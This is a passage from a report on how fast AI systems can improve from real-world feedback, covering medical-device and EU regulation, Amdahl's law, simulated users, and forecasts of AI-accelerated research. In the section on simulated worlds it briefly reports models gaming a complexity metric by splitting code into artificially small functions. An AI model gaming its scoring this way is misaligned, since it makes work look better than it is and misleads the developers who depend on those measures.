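Devices that write free text are harder to fit into such plans, because no short list of measurements covers everything they might write. Many also run on a general model from another company, which may update or retire it on its own schedule. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The agency received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently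 they act and how serious a wrong output would be. It sets no new rules, so the 2025 guidance on change control plans remains the main reference. An international group of regulators has also issued guidance on such plans for software, meant to bring countries' rules closer together (Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*).

### The EU's rules on modified systems

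The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to *high-risk* systems, such as many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider has to show in a *conformity assessment* that it meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning after sale can change without a new assessment if the provider decided on the changes beforehand and documented them.

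How long a new assessment takes depends on who carries it out. Providers of hiring software do it themselves, so the delay is the time they need to do the work. Medical devices usually have to go to an outside body, which may have a queue.

The Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as people use them, and to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. If a system keeps learning, Article 15 requires its provider to limit the risk that biased outputs shape the system's later inputs, a danger much like the one in the goblin case.

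These high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A system already on sale before the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing every old product, but it also gives them a reason not to make major improvements that an old product needs.

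Most chatbots and coding assistants are not high-risk systems under the Act. It sets separate duties for providers of the general-purpose models behind them, and does not require anyone to approve each new version. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes are large. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and training a small adapter takes far less.

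### Review first, or correct the error now

Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, hospitals and manufacturers all sent comments to the FDA. Business groups worry most about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says that rules that are too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents manufacturers and AI companies that would gain from faster approval, but delay does harm patients, because the old version stays in use with its known errors.

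A hypothetical example shows when a review is worth the delay. A program reads 1,000 scans a day and misses two tumours a day. An update would reduce this to one, so delaying it for a 90-day review would mean 90 more missed tumours if the update works. But there is a 5% chance that the update has a hidden fault and would miss six a day, four more than now. In this example, the review would always catch such a fault.

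Allowing for the 5% chance that the update is faulty, delaying it for review leads to about 86 missed tumours on average. If hospitals would notice a faulty update within 60 days, the review prevents 0.05 × 4 × 60 = 12 missed tumours, and skipping it is better. If the fault would stay hidden for two years, the review prevents 146, and the delay is worth it. Whether to review depends mostly on how long a bad update would go unnoticed. Review before release therefore makes more sense for a scan reader than for a coding assistant, because a missed tumour can take years to show, while a programmer may see a broken edit within the hour.

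A change control plan removes most of the 90 days for the updates it covers. Monitoring after release, such as having doctors re-read a random sample of scans every week, shortens the time that a bad update stays hidden. Regulators can also let a company act first and examine the correction later. Waymo, for example, had updated all its cars before it filed the school-bus recall. Acting first works best when the company can reach every copy of the system and withdraw a bad correction within hours. Both would take much longer where hospitals install updates themselves, each on its own schedule.

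## What can make the loops faster, and by how much

A company can speed up its improvement loop by adding users or robots, simulating the world or the people in it, replaying recorded cases, or letting AI do the labelling. Each method shortens only some of the stages, so the benefit depends on how much of the total time those stages take.

In the nine-day example from the first section, collecting a batch of errors takes one day, labelling four, training one, testing two and releasing one. If AI made labelling and training ten times faster, those two steps would take half a day instead of five. The other steps would still take four days, so latency would fall from 9 days to 4.5.

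### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers that divide a job between several processors. If a share f of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Here f is 5/9 and s is 10, which gives a factor of 2. Even if labelling and training took no time at all, the other four days would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 9/4, or 2.25.

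| Stages made ten times faster | Latency (days) | Speed-up | Release interval with overlapping stages (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Collection | 8.1 | 1.11 | 4 |
| Training | 8.1 | 1.11 | 4 |
| Testing | 7.2 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Labelling | 5.4 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Labelling and training | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Labelling, training and testing | 2.7 | 3.33 | 1 |

The last column is the length of the slowest stage. With faster labelling, the slowest stage is testing, so a new version can come out every two days instead of every four. An error that just misses a collection is also corrected sooner, because the next collection starts earlier and the batch then moves faster. Correcting such an error would take five and a half days, down from twelve in the first section.

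Waymo's school-bus fix took 56 days from the first known event to the last updated car. An instant rollout would have saved 12 days, making the process about 1.3 times as fast. The decision to release the fix came after 38 days, and if everything before it had gone ten times faster, the total would have been about 22 days. That estimate is optimistic, because part of the 38 days was probably spent waiting for enough incidents to show a pattern, and faster engineers can't shorten that wait.

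A faster stage can also lose the time it saves if it makes more mistakes. Suppose AI labelling cuts latency to 4.5 days, but each correction works only with probability q, and the team immediately sends every failure through the loop again. Users then wait 4.5/q days on average, which is 6 days if three quarters of corrections work and 9 days if half do. Nine days is no better than the slow loop if the slow loop's corrections always work.

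### More users and more robots

Adding users or robots shortens collection. If a team needs n outcomes, k users or robots each start r attempts a day, and each outcome takes d days to appear, then collection takes

n/(kr) + d

days. More users or robots shrink the first term and leave the second alone. Suppose a shop wants to train its chatbot on 1,000 purchases, sells 100 televisions a day, and gives customers two weeks to discover that a feature is missing. Collection takes 10 + 14 = 24 days. With ten times as many customers it takes 15 days, and with any number of customers it takes at least 14.

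The shop could still release a new version every day using outcomes from purchases made two weeks earlier, but its training data would come from a model about fourteen versions old. To get fresher data, it would have to use an earlier sign of the outcome, such as the simulated purchase that Liang and colleagues showed customers before they rated the chatbot. The shop would have to accept that this sign is sometimes wrong.

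Parallel collection helps robots more because their outcomes usually appear within minutes. The 96 robots that packed phones did almost four weeks of single-robot work in a working day. But extra attempts become less informative as a robot improves. A team needs about 100 attempts to see ten failures when the failure rate is 10%, and about 1,000 when it is 1%, so a fleet has to grow tenfold to keep finding failures at the same pace.

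*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from their own experience, reports that more data from robots working on their own often brings modest gains, which level off and sometimes reverse. This is possibly because the robots mostly collect more examples of the grasps they already make well. Grippers also wear and calibration drifts as the robots practice, and a correction that works today may stop working when someone replaces the gripper.

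### Simulated worlds

A simulator can shorten both collection and testing, since a computer can run thousands of copies of it at once and reset them instantly. Jackson and colleagues give this as one reason reinforcement learning works so well for coding. Engineers can reproduce the computer a coding agent uses much more faithfully than they can a robot's surroundings.

For robots, contact between objects is often the hard part to model. Luo and colleagues describe a robot that keeps missing a grasp because its model of contact treats a light touch as a firm hold. If the robot practises in a simulator with the same fault, it will keep succeeding there and dropping things in the real world. Engineers can correct the simulator, but they need measurements from real grasps to do so, which means simulation reduces the number of real attempts but can't replace them all. A more accurate simulator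 doesn't always help, because its data may be no more useful for training, or the robot's controller may be unable to use the finer detail.

Scoring errors are another risk. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions because a complexity metric rewards it. A coding team can discard that code and restore the earlier version. Luo and colleagues warn that on a robot, a scoring error can reinforce a faulty movement that the robot then carries out on real objects. Restoring the old software does not repair anything the robot has broken.

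### Simulated users

A simulated user can hold a conversation at any hour and reply in seconds, which saves time in collection and testing. The main problem is bias, and running more simulations does not reduce it. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of real conversations, but the simulated customers are too polite and accept a fifth of the failures that real customers would object to. The measured failure rate is then 8%. Increasing the number of simulated conversations from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the standard error from about 0.9 percentage points to about 0.09, but the measured rate is still about 2 points too low.

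This bias matters less when a team compares two versions, provided it affects both equally. But if the new version is better at sounding helpful, polite simulated customers would accept more of its failures, and the team could mistake the change in tone for an improvement. A sample of real conversations can reveal the problem, although 1,000 of them would be barely enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 8%. Keeta's first update, which did better in simulation but worse with real customers, may be an example of this problem.

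### Training on recorded cases

Replaying recorded cases shortens testing, but the recorded person can't react when the new version does something different.

Dong and colleagues train a model on its own notes about text games, and avoid this difficulty by having it write only one reply at a time. The model bases its notes on records of up to 50 games, without correct answers or scores. Software then cuts other recorded games off at each turn, and the model writes the next move. Training makes that move more like the one a frozen copy of the model would write after reading the notes. Nobody has to simulate what happens next or label the result.

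The notes alone improved play only up to a point, because they filled the model's context window. Training the lessons into the weights, which took 1,280 to 6,400 recorded games per round, raised the success rate further.

This removes the labelling stage, but also the check on whether the notes are right. Dong and colleagues train on the notes without first selecting the best ones. That is reasonable in a game that reports every time the player hits a wall or falls into a hole. In customer service, where people thanked Kongsilp's agents for failed requests, the same model might record a failure as a success.

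### AI labels

The table above suggests that replacing human labellers would save more time than speeding up any other single stage. Judge models can already replace them for some kinds of work, as long as experts keep checking the models. Suppose AI labels the whole batch in 0.4 days, and experts then spend another 0.4 days re-labelling a tenth of it before training starts. The expert check raises latency from 4.5 days to 4.9, a small delay that is worth accepting for the chance to notice when the AI's labels get worse.

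People need time for that check, though. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams that used AI assistants under time pressure. They logged 33 interactions with the AI, accepted one result and recorded no decision on 27. All three teams complained that they could not take in the AI's output fast enough, and two reduced its role or unplugged it at important moments. Some decisions may be missing only because busy people stopped filling in the log, and three teams is a very small sample. The paper proposes comparing teams with more and less time, and private assistants with shared ones, to find out what causes the problem.

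### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientific research has a similar loop, in which people propose an idea, test it and use the result to choose the next one. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

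Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage in the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, or over an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

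Amdahl's law would predict this, but the survey does not directly measure how fast science is moving. It relies on estimates from scientists recruited through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. A growing backlog is also compatible with faster progress. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a week and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the backlog grows by twelve a week instead of two. The laboratory still tests eight, but those eight could be much better if the scientists or the AI can tell which ideas are most promising before testing them.

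In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from scientists using ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise something in its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The sample was 1,819 academics enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan, and the messages don't show what they checked elsewhere. But the pattern suggests that AI saves less human attention on expert work than on routine work.

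Checking results takes far more work in some fields than in others. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, a program such as Lean can verify a formal proof automatically, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that this removed a critical bottleneck there. To check a predicted protein function, by contrast, scientists have to make the protein and test it in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

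More laboratories, including commercial ones that run experiments for others, would let scientists test more ideas at once. Automated laboratories would help too, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they are expensive and still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also suggests using AI to find suitable patients for clinical trials, which would shorten recruitment. As with the televisions, treatments would still take just as long to show their effects.

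### The case that real-world feedback will slow AI down

People who study AI disagree about whether bottlenecks like these will limit AI progress as a whole. In a 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects the world through a long chain of steps. A company has to turn a capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They give the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the mid-20th century despite the obvious drawbacks. AI that improves its own design does not remove such external limits, so they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

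Narayanan adds in slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. In this view, slow adoption also slows invention, because developers need people to use a product before they can learn how to improve it. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their framework predicts slow effects on society "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so AI's recent successes in mathematics do not refute it. But their 2025 claim that the field was nowhere close to AI that recursively improves itself looks much weaker now that AI is speeding up AI research.

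Ege Erdil's argument is more directly about the research. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, considers a *software-only singularity*, in which AI researchers keep improving AI at an accelerating pace without many more chips or much more real-world data. Erdil thought this unlikely, for three main reasons:

- A researcher's job includes a lot of messy work besides writing code and interpreting results.
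- Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as good ideas, so adding far more AI researchers would eventually leave them all waiting for computers.
- Many important improvements seem to work only at large scale, so small experiments can't reveal them.

This resembles Amdahl's law. If half of the time in AI research goes on running experiments, then making all the thinking and coding instantaneous would only double the speed of research. The limit would be higher if AI also chose better experiments and needed fewer of them, but nobody knows how much higher. Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" and gave a roughly 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

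### The case that AI research will soon speed up

By November 2026 there was evidence of a real acceleration. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

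They stress that a 1.7-fold overall speed-up in research is far more impressive than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If half of research time went to experiments that AI can't shorten, the other half would have to go almost six times faster to produce that speed-up.

In the update, Lifland and colleagues all now expect AI that can outperform a whole team of the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their separate methods mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but the methods are not fully independent because several rely on the same recent acceleration. They also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

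In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing AI research with mathematics. He argues that AI is best at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI research consists largely of such problems. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. AI can therefore contribute a great deal by persistently trying combinations of known ideas, even if it seldom invents a new theory. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

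The comparison is persuasive for small experiments that give a clear score. It is less persuasive for ideas that researchers can test only in a large training run, because checking most proofs takes far less computation than such a run. Patel also describes METR's finding as a doubling of progress on well-scoped tasks, which leaves open how much AI has sped up the rest of the work.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel brought together Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil still thought the evidence was too weak to give a software-only singularity more than a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo replied that once AI automates research, weaknesses such as needing too much data will disappear fairly quickly.

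METR's estimate supports the faster view, because it shows that the bottlenecks have not prevented a substantial speed-up so far. It does not settle whether research could become ten times faster with roughly the same computing power, which Erdil doubts.

### Faster research and reliable products

Kokotajlo's point about data also applies to the loops in robots and cars. A robot that learns a new grasp from ten attempts instead of a thousand needs far fewer resets, and a model that learns from one complaint needs fewer users. Even Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. But Luo and colleagues found no physical study that had isolated a gain from a robot system improving how it improves.

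Learning from fewer examples does not reduce the number of uses needed to show that a rare error is gone. The rule of three applies whether a person or an AI wrote the fix. Better AI researchers could reduce the need for such evidence by building more realistic simulators or proving that parts of the software are correct, but they would still need some real use to show that the simulator or the proof matches the real system.

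Faster research would therefore probably improve coding assistants sooner than driverless cars or medical devices. Patel (2026) concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models' limited ability to learn still makes them less productive at office work.

Regulators and companies can shorten some of the remaining delays if they accept more risk. For example, a regulator can shorten a 90-day review, and a company can test on more users at once. Nobody can shorten a five-year follow-up of cancer patients in the same way, but doctors may be able to act on an earlier sign that predicts survival well. Researchers first have to confirm that it does by comparing the sign with patients' survival five years later.
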